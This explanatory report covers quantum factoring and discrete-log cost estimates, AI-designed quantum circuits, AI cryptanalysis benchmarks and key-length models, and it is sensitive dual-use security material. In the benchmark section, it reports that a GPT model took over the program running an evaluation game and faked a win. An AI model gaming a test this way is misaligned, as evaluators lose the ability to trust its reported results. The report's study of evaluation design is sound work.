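Shor's algorithm factors a number by finding how often a sequence repeats. For the toy RSA modulus 33, one such sequence is the remainders when successive powers of 5 are divided by 33. They are 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20, 1 and then repeat, so the period is 10. Halfway through the period, 5^5 leaves a remainder of 23. Since 5^10 leaves a remainder of 1, 23² − 1 = 22 × 24 must be a multiple of 33. The greatest common divisor of 22 and 33 is 11, and that of 24 and 33 is 3, which gives both factors. Some starting numbers, such as 2, fail, and the attacker then tries another.

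For RSA-2048 the period usually has hundreds of digits, so no ordinary computer could step through the sequence. A quantum computer stores data in qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1 called a superposition. A row of qubits can hold a superposition of all the exponents, and one run of the circuit computes the power for every exponent. Measuring the qubits at this point would give only one random result, so the algorithm first applies a quantum Fourier transform, which makes the contributions that don't fit the period cancel out. The measurement then usually gives a number from which an ordinary computer can work out the period.

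The attack on elliptic curves finds the private key, x, from a pattern that repeats across two variables, a and b. The public key Q is x copies of the starting point G. The quantum computer computes a copies of G plus b copies of Q for all pairs (a, b). Increasing a by x and reducing b by 1 leaves the sum unchanged, so the direction in which the pattern repeats reveals x.

Longer keys give little protection against quantum attacks. With ordinary multiplication, the work needed to break an RSA key grows roughly as the cube of its length, so doubling the length multiplies the work by about eight.

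### Grover's algorithm and AES-128

Ciphers such as AES have no such period to find, so the relevant quantum attack is Grover's search. Each step tests a superposition of all the keys against a known plaintext and slightly increases the weight on the correct one. For AES-128 this takes about 2^64 steps, one after another, or about 585,000 years at one microsecond per step.

One microsecond per step is optimistic because each step includes a full AES encryption. Several of the estimates below allow 10 microseconds just for the control electronics to respond to a measurement. If each encryption needed 100 of these responses in sequence, each step would take a millisecond and the search would take 585 million years.

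Adding machines speeds up this search less than it would an ordinary one. If M machines split the keys equally, each needs √(2^128/M) steps, so the time falls only by a factor of √M, and four machines halve it. Finishing in one year at a microsecond per step would take about 340 billion machines. AES-256 needs about 2^128 steps, or 10^25 years on one machine at that speed.

AI can speed up quantum search only by a constant factor, because any black-box search provably needs on the order of √N steps. In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported such an improvement, which CIOL describes as a 2.57-fold gain in a specific implementation of Grover's algorithm. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) considered machines that test several candidates at once in a list with several correct entries. Their AI agents reduced the expected number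 of rounds by a factor of up to 2.57 for finding all the correct entries and up to 1.22 for finding any one of them. With only one correct entry, the agents matched the best published method, so the gain does not apply to finding a single AES key. Someone attacking many users' keys together might benefit, but a factor of 2.57 reduces security by less than 1.4 bits.

### Physical and logical qubits

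A physical qubit is a piece of hardware, such as a superconducting circuit or a trapped atom. Even good ones fail about once in a thousand operations, but an attack on RSA-2048 needs billions of operations. Error correction therefore spreads each logical qubit, the reliable unit that the algorithm uses, over many physical ones. The machine repeatedly runs checks that reveal errors without revealing the data, because measuring the data would destroy the superposition. A program called a decoder, running on an ordinary computer, uses the results to work out which errors probably occurred.

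The most common scheme, the surface code, arranges a logical qubit as a grid d qubits wide, where d is the code's distance. It uses 2d² − 1 physical qubits, including those for the checks. If each operation fails with probability p, a rule of thumb for the logical error rate per round of checks is

0.1 × (p / 1%)^((d+1)/2)

When the physical error rate p is 0.1%, increasing the code distance d by 2 makes logical errors ten times rarer. At a distance of 27, each logical qubit requires 1,457 physical qubits and has an error rate of about 10^-15. An attack on RSA-2048 needs roughly that error rate, because keeping 1,400 logical qubits for five days at a million rounds a second gives about 6 × 10^14 opportunities for an error. If p is above 1%, adding physical qubits makes logical errors more common.

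### From 20 million qubits to 23,000

In 2019, Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that 20 million physical qubits could factor an RSA-2048 key in eight hours. Gidney's 2025 revision needs fewer than a million qubits and takes less than a week, including five days of continuous operation, according to The Quantum Insider's *Google Researcher Lowers Quantum Bar to Crack RSA Encryption* (2025). In October 2026, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues estimated 22,593 qubits in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*. Most of them work at Alice & Bob, a company that builds cat qubits.

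| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Time | Qubits × hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 160 million |
| Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | about 5 days | up to 120 million |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 1.7 million |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, faster version | 611,000 | 1.25 hours | 0.8 million |

Gidney's revision made the machine more than 20 times smaller, but the machine must run for longer, and the last column fell by only perhaps a quarter. Much of the reduction in size comes from a method, proposed by Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher, that avoids very long numbers. For example, to multiply 13 by 17, one can work with remainders modulo 5, 7 and 11. The product has remainders 1, 4 and 1, and 221 is the only number below 385 with those remainders. For RSA-2048 the machine uses about 20,000 primes of around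 20 bits each. It handles them one at a time, reusing the same qubits, and adds each result to a running total of which it keeps only the leading 33 bits or so. This reduced the logical qubits needed from about 6,200 to about 1,400. Gidney also packed idle logical qubits more densely.

The 2019 and 2025 estimates assume the same hardware: a flat grid with links only between neighbours, a 0.1% error rate, a microsecond per round of checks and 10 microseconds for the electronics to respond. The cat-qubit estimate uses the same two timings but a different kind of qubit. A cat qubit stores its value in a microwave field that oscillates in one of two opposite phases, which makes accidental flips between 0 and 1 (bit flips) extremely rare. The code then has to correct only the other kind of error, phase flips, which takes far fewer qubits. Pappalardo and colleagues assume a phase-flip probability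 of 0.05% and no bit flips at all, which corresponds to about 100 years between bit flips. If a qubit has a bit flip about once an hour, their estimate doubles to about 45,000 qubits.

Other recent estimates are also lower because they assume more capable hardware. Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reports estimates of 100,000 qubits, from February 2026, and 10,000, from the Californian company Oratomic. The first uses denser codes, which need links between distant qubits. Oratomic's uses atoms, which can be moved next to each other, but a round of checks usually takes hundreds of times longer on atoms than on a superconducting chip. In 2025 Gidney wrote that he saw no way to cut his qubit count by another factor of ten without changing his physical assumptions. The later estimates don't contradict him, because they change those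 assumptions.

Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys, so breaking them takes a shorter calculation. In March 2026 Google researchers estimated that fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits could break a 256-bit key in minutes. Their circuits use at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or slightly more qubits and 70 million gates. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1. Arithmetic needs many of these gates, and they take a lot of resources on error-corrected machines, so researchers often measure the length of a calculation by counting them. Google published a cryptographic proof that it had the circuits, but not the circuits themselves. Pappalardo and colleagues estimated that an attack on Bitcoin's curve would take no more than 30,000 cat qubits and one hour. That is about 57 times less machine time than they estimated for RSA-2048, although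 a 256-bit curve is harder for ordinary computers to break.

### Circuits that AI helped to design

Infosecurity Magazine reported that a paper published on 23 November 2026 used AI to make the quantum attack on RSA-2048 more efficient, but the magazine did not name the paper. The description fits *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which appeared online that week. This paper is easy to confuse with work that Google DeepMind announced on 23 November in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026). But DeepMind's preprint had been public since 6 November, according to Exame's *IA do Google reduz em até 290 vezes recursos exigidos* (2026), and factoring is not among the preprint's five problems. Its largest gain, a factor of 290, was for computing the arcsine,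 which Shor's algorithm does not need. Li and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though they adapted Google researchers' method for checking circuits.

Li and colleagues started from Gidney's 2025 design. For each small prime, the machine looks up values in a table that depends on the exponent, which takes many Toffoli gates. The new circuits share each lookup among up to 24 primes. Each extra prime in a batch needs about 26 more qubits, so beyond about 22 primes the added qubits outweigh the gates saved by sharing lookups.

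| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Qubits × gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney, published settings | 1,435 | 6.39 billion | 9.2 trillion |
| Gidney, settings with the lowest product | 1,691 | 4.71 billion | 8.0 trillion |
| Li and colleagues, fewest qubits | 1,306 | 6.29 billion | 8.2 trillion |
| Li and colleagues, two primes per batch | 1,359 | 4.58 billion | 6.2 trillion |
| Li and colleagues, lowest product | 2,433 | 0.98 billion | 2.4 trillion |

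The product of qubits and gates fell by 70% between the two lowest-product versions. The saving came entirely from using fewer gates, since the number of logical qubits rose. The minimum number of logical qubits matters most to an attacker who struggles to build a large enough machine, and it fell only from 1,323 (the lowest Gidney's design allows) to 1,306.

The physical saving may also be smaller than 70%. The machine also runs many two-qubit gates that each take fewer resources than a Toffoli gate, about 13 for each Toffoli gate in the smallest circuit and nearly 90 in the widest ones. Multiplying these ratios by the Toffoli counts gives roughly 80 to 90 billion two-qubit gates in both cases, so AI removed hardly any of them. Some can run at the same time, depending on the chip's layout. Li and colleagues leave the full calculation of physical qubits and running time to later work.

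Nobody can test such a circuit by running it, and random simulations would miss rare errors, such as a number overflowing the few qubits reserved for it. Li and colleagues proved limits on how often overflows happen. They also checked six circuits gate by gate for every prime, using 32 random inputs and a separate calculation that covers all possible measurement results. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) used AI agents to formalise the whole attack, from the period to the prime factor. Machine checking removes much of the delay that slowed the work on AES, and lets an AI model try thousands of designs without accepting faulty ones.

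Li and colleagues credit GPT-6 Astra with the main improvements, but *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (Sharma and Lau, 2026), which came out the same month, also shares lookups between primes. Li and colleagues' circuits need 25% to 43% fewer Toffoli gates than Sharma and Lau's, with the same number of qubits or fewer. If people could have produced Sharma and Lau's circuits without AI, then AI reduced the gate count by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8, much less than the comparison with Gidney's older design suggests.

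Similar methods work on other circuits. Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, had models propose designs and an independent program score them. The designs used fewer Toffoli gates and fewer qubits in seven of eight tasks. In the eighth, the search found a new way to compute inverses modulo a prime, the step that uses the most resources when adding two points on an elliptic curve. Crichigno and Flammia (2026), in *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents*, reduced the resources needed for other circuits by up to 73%. AI will therefore probably keep finding savings wherever a program can score the designs. No useful lower bound on the size of a factoring circuit is known, so Shor's algorithm, unlike Grover's search, has no proven minimum near today's estimates.

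### Decoding

Shirobokov and colleagues note that machine learning already helps with decoding and with controlling quantum hardware. Google DeepMind's AlphaQubit, a neural network from 2024, made about 6% fewer errors than the most accurate earlier decoder on data from a Google chip, and about 30% fewer than a faster one. It was too slow to keep up with a superconducting quantum computer. A successor announced in late 2025 decoded each round of error correction in a microsecond, but only up to a code distance of 11.

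A better decoder lets each logical qubit use fewer physical ones. By the rule of thumb above, a decoder that makes 30% fewer errors reduces the distance needed by about a third of a unit, which saves about 2% of the physical qubits at a distance of 27. The saving is larger if the decoder also makes errors fall faster as the code grows. If they fell twelvefold instead of tenfold for every 2 units of distance, a distance of 25 would be enough, and each logical qubit would need 14% fewer physical ones. AI may save more qubits by finding denser codes, but people designed the codes that gave the largest reductions so far.

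### The machines that exist

The largest array of atoms reported by the end of 2025, at Caltech, held 6,100 qubits. That is more than a quarter of the cat-qubit estimate and over half of Oratomic's, but the array only stored qubits and did not calculate with them. Machines that correct errors are much smaller. Alice & Bob's *Our estimate for factoring RSA-2048 with cat qubits* (October 2026) gave two examples of progress with logical qubits: Google's Willow chip, which has 105 physical qubits, and a Quantinuum machine on which several logical qubits outperformed physical ones after researchers discarded the runs with detected errors. Discarding runs would not work for a calculation that lasts days, because almost every run would contain a detected error.

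Willow held one logical qubit at a code distance of 7, with an error rate of about 0.14% per round. An attack on RSA-2048 would need about 1,400 logical qubits with an error rate around a trillion times lower. Increasing the distance by 2 roughly halved the error rate on Willow, whereas Gidney's assumptions imply a tenfold reduction. At Willow's rate of improvement, the attack would need a distance of about 81, or about 13,000 physical qubits per logical qubit. More accurate hardware would therefore shrink the machine more than any of the AI-designed circuits has.

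The required calculations are also much longer than early error-corrected quantum computers are projected to handle. Shirobokov and colleagues cite a projection of about a million operations for these machines. Li and colleagues' circuits need about a thousand times that number of Toffoli gates, and Google's elliptic-curve circuits need 70 to 90 times that number.

AI can help with some of the remaining engineering. For example, Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its AlphaEvolve system designed circuits for molecular simulations on Willow with ten times less error than earlier ones. But someone still has to make the chips, wire and cool them, and keep thousands of them working together for days. Better circuits don't remove these fixed costs, but they can let the finished machine break more keys. A machine that took five days per RSA-2048 key could break 73 keys a year. If the 70% saving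 carried over fully to a machine of the same size, that machine could break about 240. As with the satellite phones, this matters most to an agency with many targets.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group advised against delaying the move to post-quantum schemes over Anthropic's quantum attack on structured lattices, Infosecurity Magazine reported, because a quantum computer could break existing systems with far fewer resources than that attack needs. Factoring an RSA-2048 key is now estimated to take 2^30 Toffoli gates, while 2^1000 operations would not be enough for the lattice attack on ML-KEM-512.

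## What cryptanalysis benchmarks measure

The attacks described so far are mostly successes that somebody chose to publish, so they are weak evidence of how often AI models fail. A benchmark gives every model the same tasks and counts the failures too. The main one for cryptanalysis is *CryptanalysisBench*, which researchers at Anthropic and four universities released in July 2026.

### Tasks and automatic checks

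Each of the 191 tasks concerns one published scheme. NIST's competitions supplied 183 of them: 15 block ciphers, 50 hash functions, 55 lightweight schemes for small devices and 63 post-quantum schemes. The six families of schemes covered are block ciphers, hash functions, digital signatures, public-key encryption, key establishment and authenticated encryption, which also detects tampering.

Tier 1 contains 49 schemes that people have already broken in practice. Tier 2 contains 142 schemes for which the researchers found either no published attack or only attacks too slow to run. Models attack most Tier 2 schemes at full strength and in easy, medium and hard versions with shorter keys, fewer rounds or other reduced parameters. Seven well-known ciphers from Tier 2, including AES, also form a challenge set. The researchers cut each cipher to a number of rounds at which the best known attack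 is only just impractical, such as seven rounds for AES.

Tests like those of Maskey and colleagues give a model some ciphertext to decrypt. In this benchmark, the model gets the scheme's source code and has to write a program that wins a formal game, such as recovering a key, forging a message or finding a collision. A separate program, the challenger, holds the secrets and answers only the queries that the game allows. The benchmark then runs the attack again with fresh keys. In games where a guess is right half the time, the attack has to win at least 17 of 20 rounds. Random guessing would achieve this about 0.13% of the time.

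Separating the two programs matters because models also try to cheat. In an earlier version of the benchmark, a GPT model took over the program that ran the game and faked a win, which the checker accepted.

Each model had two hours per attempt, eight processor cores and 20 gigabytes of memory, and the finished attack could run for another two hours. Models were allowed to download software but not to look up the scheme, and the researchers checked the logs for violations. A scheme counted as broken if either of two attempts succeeded.

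### Results

The researchers tested three Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, an open model that anyone can download.

| Model | Tier 1 schemes broken (of 49) | Tier 2 schemes broken at full strength (of 135) | Tier 2 schemes broken in any version | Easy versions broken by genuine cryptanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 (65%) | 6 | 24 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 (73%) | 8 | 37 | 21 |
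| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 (76%) | 9 | 29 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 (76%) | 10 | 31 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 (86%) | 12 | 61 | 38 |

In Tier 1, the models mostly identified the same weaknesses but differed in whether they could turn them into working code in time. A common mistake was to hand the problem to a general-purpose equation solver that never finished. Another was to attempt full key recovery when a forgery would have been enough.

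The full-strength results in Tier 2 are less alarming than they look. The five models together broke 14 schemes, but ten of these breaks exploited programming mistakes in the designers' sample code and would fail against a correct implementation. The specifications of LIMA and DAGS left out a necessary precaution, and only SpoC and KINDI had flawed designs.

The weakened versions cause a similar problem. Each model had eight or nine wins that exploited a flaw accidentally introduced by the weakening, such as a shortened hash function that ignored part of its input. Genuine attacks also became rare as the versions got harder. Mythos 5 broke about eight of the hard versions by cryptanalysis, and the other models broke about one each.

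### New flaws in SpoC and KINDI

SpoC is a lightweight authenticated cipher that reached the second round of a NIST competition. It loads the key and a public value into an internal state, then repeatedly scrambles that state. The 128-bit version skips the first scrambling if there is nothing to encrypt or authenticate. An attacker who gets the cipher to process one empty message and one single-block message can combine the replies to learn the whole state after one scrambling. The scrambling is reversible, so the attacker can undo it and read the key. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 found this attack independently, using the same two queries. Earlier published attacks worked only on weakened versions or needed large amounts of data.

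KINDI is a lattice scheme for establishing keys. Many such schemes protect against altered ciphertexts by encrypting the decrypted message again and rejecting the ciphertext if the result differs. KINDI's designers left out this step to save time, because they had a proof that only one ciphertext could lead to any given shared key. Mythos 5 found that the proof was wrong. Some small changes to a ciphertext leave the shared key the same, and an attacker who can observe which ones do gradually learns the private key.

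As far as the researchers know, nobody had published either flaw before. But neither scheme became a standard, and few people have had a reason to study them since. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) argues that AI agents could end security that depends on a shortage of expert attention. The two discoveries are more consistent with AI examining neglected schemes than with AI inventing a new kind of mathematics.

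### Extrapolating from weakened versions

If the work an attack takes rises steadily as a cipher gets stronger, results on weak versions can be used to predict the work needed at full strength. Suppose a model breaks versions of a cipher with 20-bit, 24-bit and 28-bit keys. These successes alone don't show that it found anything better than trying every key, because a computer that tests a billion keys a second can try all 2^28 in about a quarter of a second. Trying every 128-bit key would take 2^100 times as much work.

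The trend is interesting only if the attacks are much faster than exhaustive search. Suppose they take 2^15, 2^17 and 2^19 steps for 20-, 24- and 28-bit keys, so that each extra 4 bits multiplies the work by four. If that trend continued, a 128-bit key would take 2^69 steps, which a million machines each doing a billion steps a second could finish in about a week.

However, 128 bits is 26 times as far from the middle measurement as the outer two are, so an error of a factor of two in each outer measurement can change the prediction from a broken cipher to a secure one. If the true step counts at 20 and 28 bits were 2^16 and 2^18, the prediction would fall to 2^43 steps, or under three hours on one machine. If they were 2^14 and 2^20, it would rise to 2^95 steps, and the million machines would need more than a million years.

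Even with exact measurements, the prediction holds only if one method works at every key length; three separate tricks that each depend on a small key do not form a trend. Attackers must also be able to obtain the data the method needs at full key length. An attack that needs 2^(k/2) plaintexts for a k-bit key needs only 16,384 at 28 bits, but 2^64 at 128 bits, which would take 585 years to encrypt at a billion a second. The weakened versions must also resemble the full cipher. If they have fewer rounds as well as shorter keys, the attack may work only because rounds were removed.

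The best attacks on AES reduced to five and six rounds take about 2^16 and 2^40 steps. Extending the exponents in a straight line gives 2^64 steps for seven rounds, but the best attack takes about 2^100. The extrapolation underestimates the work by a factor of 2^36 and so overstates the danger. It could also understate the danger if someone found a method that became effective only at larger sizes.

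A better approach is to use the small versions to test a theory of why the attack works, then use that theory to calculate how much computation the attack would take at full strength. Cryptographers use this method to estimate how much computation it would take to attack large lattices. *CryptanalysisBench* can't yet support this, because it records only whether an attack succeeded within the time limit. The difficulty levels are also rough. For most schemes, the researchers asked Opus 4.8 to propose versions that would take between 2^30 and 2^80 operations to break, and they acknowledge that this process is brittle.

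### AICrypto and CrypFormBench

Two other benchmarks test different skills. *AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 models 135 multiple-choice questions, 150 hacking challenges with planted weaknesses, and 30 proofs to write. It also tested human experts on each type of task, which *CryptanalysisBench* does not. The best models matched or beat the experts at recalling concepts, exploiting common weaknesses and writing routine proofs, but still struggled with abstract mathematics and problems that required many steps. Planted weaknesses are easier to find than natural ones because the people who plant them intend them to be found.

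The human baseline is useful, but it compares a model working alone with an expert working alone, whereas uplift depends on how much better the expert does with the model. A model that scores below the expert could still help a great deal by doing the programming. A higher-scoring model might add nothing on a problem that neither it nor the expert can solve.

*CrypFormBench* (2026) is closer to defensive work. Models translate a description of a scheme into one of seven languages that verification software can check. Some tasks assume the encryption is unbreakable and look for flaws in how the parties use it. Others involve attackers with limited computing power and a small chance of success. An earlier benchmark covered only the first kind, for 18 protocols. Neither *AICrypto* nor *CryptanalysisBench* tests this translation, which could reduce the work of checking a design or an attack that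 nobody can run.

### From a score to uplift

Nearly all the Tier 1 attacks are old and public, so they may be in models' training data. Opus 4.8 recognised the 1980s cipher FEAL-4 from its source code and recalled how people had broken it. The benchmark instructs models not to rely on remembered solutions, but this can make recall harder to detect, because a model may present a remembered attack as a new derivation.

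To test how much knowing an attack helps, the researchers repeated Tier 1 with the published attacks included among the files. The number of schemes solved rose from 36 to 45 for Opus 4.8, from 37 to 40 for Sonnet 5, and from 42 to 44 for Mythos 5. On close to half of the schemes they solved, the models never opened the document describing the attack. Sonnet 5 once treated it as a leaked solution and avoided it. Memory is therefore probably not the main reason for the strongest models' scores, and Tier 1 mostly measures how well a model can build an attack rather than find one.

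The signature scheme AIMer provides a cleaner test, because an efficient attack on it first appeared in May 2026, after the models' stated training cutoffs. The attacker sees outputs computed from one secret and many public values, and the task gets harder with fewer public values. The human researchers' attack takes about an hour with 15 values and 33 hours with 11. Two models succeeded with 25 values, using a shortcut that is not in the human paper, but none succeeded with 15. The models' failure with 11 is weaker evidence, since even the human attack would have exceeded the benchmark's usual two-hour limit.

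The newly discovered flaws are now public too. A later model that breaks SpoC may have learned the flaw from *CryptanalysisBench*, so the benchmark needs new tasks to remain informative.

A fixed budget, by contrast, makes models look weaker. When the researchers gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours instead of two, it broke 47 Tier 1 schemes, up from 42, and at least one version each of 75 Tier 2 schemes, up from 61. In about 49 of the 57 tasks that changed from failure to success, the model had already found the weakness in the shorter run. One of the new successes was SIKE, which the model broke in 8.9 hours. SIKE is a post-quantum candidate that had reached the fourth round of NIST's competition before people broke it.

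A determined attacker could go much further than benchmark results suggest. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) credits the benchmark with the attacks on HAWK and AES, but Anthropic found those in separate searches that ran for days. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* reports that models without purpose-built tools stall on difficult cryptanalysis, so a low score may reflect poor tools.

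The benchmark does favour the models in one way, because its instructions state that the scheme can be broken efficiently. This probably prevents the kind of refusal that delayed the AES attack. Someone attacking a deployed cipher has no such assurance and may give up sooner.

Automatic checking also limits which attacks count. The improved attack on seven-round AES would score nothing, because nobody can run it. Even the practical attack on HAWK-256 would fail, since it needs far more computing time than the benchmark allows. A model with a low score might therefore still make a discovery that would lead cryptographers to abandon a scheme. But an attacker could immediately use any attack that does score, if anyone relied on the scheme.

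People have broken all 49 Tier 1 schemes without AI, so the scores do not show that AI makes any of those attacks newly possible. AI may make them much less work, but nobody measured how long a programmer with the papers and ordinary software would take, which is the largest gap in the results. For FEAL-4, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 translated the cipher into equations and gave them to a standard solver, which a competent programmer could also do.

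The benchmark is better suited to comparing models with each other. Within the Claude family, Haiku 4.5 broke no Tier 1 schemes, Sonnet 4.5 broke nine, Opus 4.6 broke 30 and Mythos 5 broke 42. This is good evidence of progress, but it doesn't show that AI takes an attacker from zero to 42, because an attacker without AI can do more than Haiku 4.5. Uplift also depends on access to the models. The researchers could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because the companies' safeguards blocked the work, and they could use Mythos 5 only because they were collaborating with Anthropic.

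### Newer models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full set of *CryptanalysisBench* scores for a model released after July, although Anthropic said that month that it would keep using the benchmark to track progress. System cards, which are companies' reports on a new model's abilities and risks, are not known to include a cryptanalysis score either. The summary of Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists tests of finding and exploiting software flaws.

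Scores on those other tests have risen quickly. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Better programming and persistence should also help with Tier 1, where models usually fail at implementation. It is less clear that they help with finding a new attack on a well-studied cipher.

The closest thing to a newer result is from November, when the Chinese company MiniMax ran an unreleased model on Tier 2. MiniMax claims the model found collisions for the full version of the hash function Waterfall in 0.045 seconds on one core. Mythos 5 had broken only weakened versions of Waterfall in July, including the hard one, so in this case success on a weakened version came before the claimed full break. But Mythos 5 also broke the hard version of Twofish, a finalist in the AES competition,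 and nobody has broken the full cipher.

Pass-or-fail scoring can miss significant progress, as MiniMax's other claims illustrate. In July, models had broken the hash function Blender and the key-establishment scheme LOCKER only through mistakes in the sample code. MiniMax reports that its model also broke the underlying designs, in LOCKER's case after repairing the code. Breaking a design is much more significant than exploiting a coding mistake, but the score would not change because both schemes already counted as broken. These are the company's own claims, though others can easily check collisions.

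### A trial that would measure uplift

Researchers could directly measure how much AI helps attackers by randomly assigning people to attack encryption schemes with or without it. Both groups should get the same papers, mathematical software, deadline and budget, so that the group without AI could spend on computing time or assistants what the other group spends on a model. Researchers would need to report results separately for cryptanalysts and for programmers with no background in cryptography, because AI may help them in different ways.

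The schemes would have to be new and unpublished, so that neither the participants nor the models could know an attack in advance. Designers could supply schemes of several strengths, some with planted flaws and others with no known flaws, without telling participants which were which. Each participant could attack some schemes with AI and others without it, in random order, to reduce the effect of differences in skill. Software could check the attacks that run, and cryptographers would grade written arguments for the rest without knowing whether AI had helped.

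The main result would be p₁ − p₀, the difference in the share of attempts that succeed before the deadline. The organisers could also record the time spent finding, building and checking each attack, to see which of these steps AI shortened.

Smaller effects take more attempts to detect. If people succeed 20% of the time without AI and 50% with it, about 39 attempts in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If AI raises success only to 30%, each group needs about 290. These figures assume independent attempts, so a trial would need somewhat more if each person made several. At 40 hours per attempt and $200 an hour, the smaller trial's 78 attempts would cost about $620,000 in labour. Spending another $100,000 on each attempt, the price of Anthropic's HAWK search, would add $7.8 million. A large AI company or a government could afford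 that, but finding enough expert cryptanalysts might be harder.

Such a trial would measure uplift against new and lightly studied schemes. It could not measure uplift against full AES, because both groups would almost certainly fail whether the AI added nothing or raised the chance of success from one in a million to one in a thousand.

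## Cost-based models of security and what they miss

Nobody can run a useful trial against full AES, so the people who choose key lengths estimate what the best published attack would cost to run, then make keys long enough that no plausible attacker could pay for it. This works well when attacks improve gradually, but less well when an AI search can find a much better attack in a few days.

### Lenstra and Verheul's formula

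Lenstra and Verheul's *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001) set out what they believed was the first uniform method for choosing key lengths. Their starting point is DES, a US standard cipher from 1977 with a 56-bit key, which they assume was good enough for business use until 1982. Breaking DES in software takes about 500,000 Mips Years, where one Mips Year is a year's work on a DEC VAX 11/780, a computer of the late 1970s. They then calculate how much work would be equally out of reach in a later year.

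| Input | Default value |
|---|---|
| Year until which users trusted DES | 1982 |
| Time for computing power per dollar to double | 18 months |
| Time for attackers' budgets to double | 10 years |
| Time for better methods to halve the work of breaking an RSA key | 18 months |
| The same for elliptic curves | no progress |

For year y, the work that should be out of reach is

W(y) = 500,000 × 2^((y − 1982)/1.5) × 2^((y − 1982)/10) Mips Years

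In 2030 this is about 6 × 10^16 Mips Years, or 2^36.8 times the work needed to break DES. A symmetric key therefore needs 36.8 more bits than the 56 in DES, or about 93 in total.

For RSA, Lenstra and Verheul start from a 512-bit key that researchers factored in 1999 using less than 10,000 Mips Years. They extrapolate to longer keys with the usual estimate for the number field sieve, then allow for better methods. If the work needed to factor a given key halves every 18 months, it falls by a factor of about 1.7 million between 1999 and 2030, and a key has to be 2,493 bits long in 2030. If the work halves every nine months, it falls by a factor of 2.8 trillion, and the required length rises to about 3,570 bits.

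Doubling the rate of progress makes the required key only 43% longer, because factoring gets harder so quickly as keys grow. For elliptic curves, the 2030 key length rises from 176 bits with no progress to 215 bits if the work needed to break a key halves every 18 months. A relatively small increase in key length can therefore guard against steady progress, even when it is fast.

Lenstra and Verheul chose 18 months because better methods had helped factoring about as much as faster hardware over the previous 25 years. Official bodies make their own judgements. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry, 2020) lists minimum RSA lengths of 2,048 bits from NIST for use until 2030 and 3,000 bits from the German agency BSI until 2026. Lenstra and Verheul's formula gives 2,236 bits for 2026. Lenstra points out in *Key Lengths* that standards, vendors and compatibility with older systems decide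 most key lengths in practice.

### NIST's categories and the price of memory

NIST defines its post-quantum security categories by comparing an attack on a scheme with a benchmark attack on AES or a hash function, so the categories don't depend on forecasts of computer prices. NIST's estimates for the benchmarks on ordinary computers are below.

| Category | Benchmark attack | Logic gates |
|---|---|---|
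| 1 | Search for an AES-128 key | 2^143 |
| 2 | Collision in a 256-bit hash | 2^146 |
| 3 | Search for an AES-192 key | 2^207 |
| 4 | Collision in a 384-bit hash | 2^210 |
| 5 | Search for an AES-256 key | 2^272 |

Cheaper computing lowers the cost of both the attack and the benchmark, so a category doesn't have to be tied to a date. But the comparison depends on which resources you count. Searching for an AES key takes almost no memory, whereas the best attacks on lattices take an enormous amount. The designers of Kyber, which became ML-KEM, estimated that breaking its smallest version would take about 2^151 gates and 2^94 bits of memory, which is more than 10,000 times the capacity of all the world's storage devices. If memory is ignored, the scheme clears its benchmark by only 8 bits.

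One way to account for memory is to measure an attack's full cost, which is the amount of hardware it occupies multiplied by the time it occupies it. On a 256-bit curve, Shanks' method and Pollard's rho method for discrete logarithms both take about 2^128 steps, but Shanks' method also stores about 2^128 points, while Pollard's stores very few. Michael Wiener calculated in 2004 that the full cost of Shanks' method grows as n^(2/3), where n is the number of points on the curve, even if many processors share the memory. That is about 2^171 for this curve, so an attacker should choose Pollard's method.

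Lenstra and Verheul left memory out because the number field sieve's memory grows only with the square root of its running time, and they expected memory to get cheaper as fast as processors. This omission can only make factoring look easier than it is, which is the safer mistake, whereas including memory can make an attack look harder than it is. In 2023 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein accused NIST of overstating the security of Kyber's smallest version by multiplying two costs that it should have added.

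These methods differ in what they count, but all assume that an attacker's cost is close to that of running the best published attack, with some allowance for steady progress. They include only one of an attacker's four costs, the cost of running the attack.

### A fall of 2^26 in 60 hours

This assumption failed for HAWK-256, the practice version of the withdrawn signature scheme. Anthropic's attack made recovering a key about 67 million (2^26) times easier. If the work of breaking a scheme halved every 18 months, a reduction that large would take 39 years. The AI search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

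The new attack costs about $18 per key to run, while the old one would have cost $1.2 billion at the same price per step. An attacker with $1 million could have paid for the search that found the new attack and still recovered 50,000 keys. A defender who considered only the cost of running the old attack would have ruled this attacker out.

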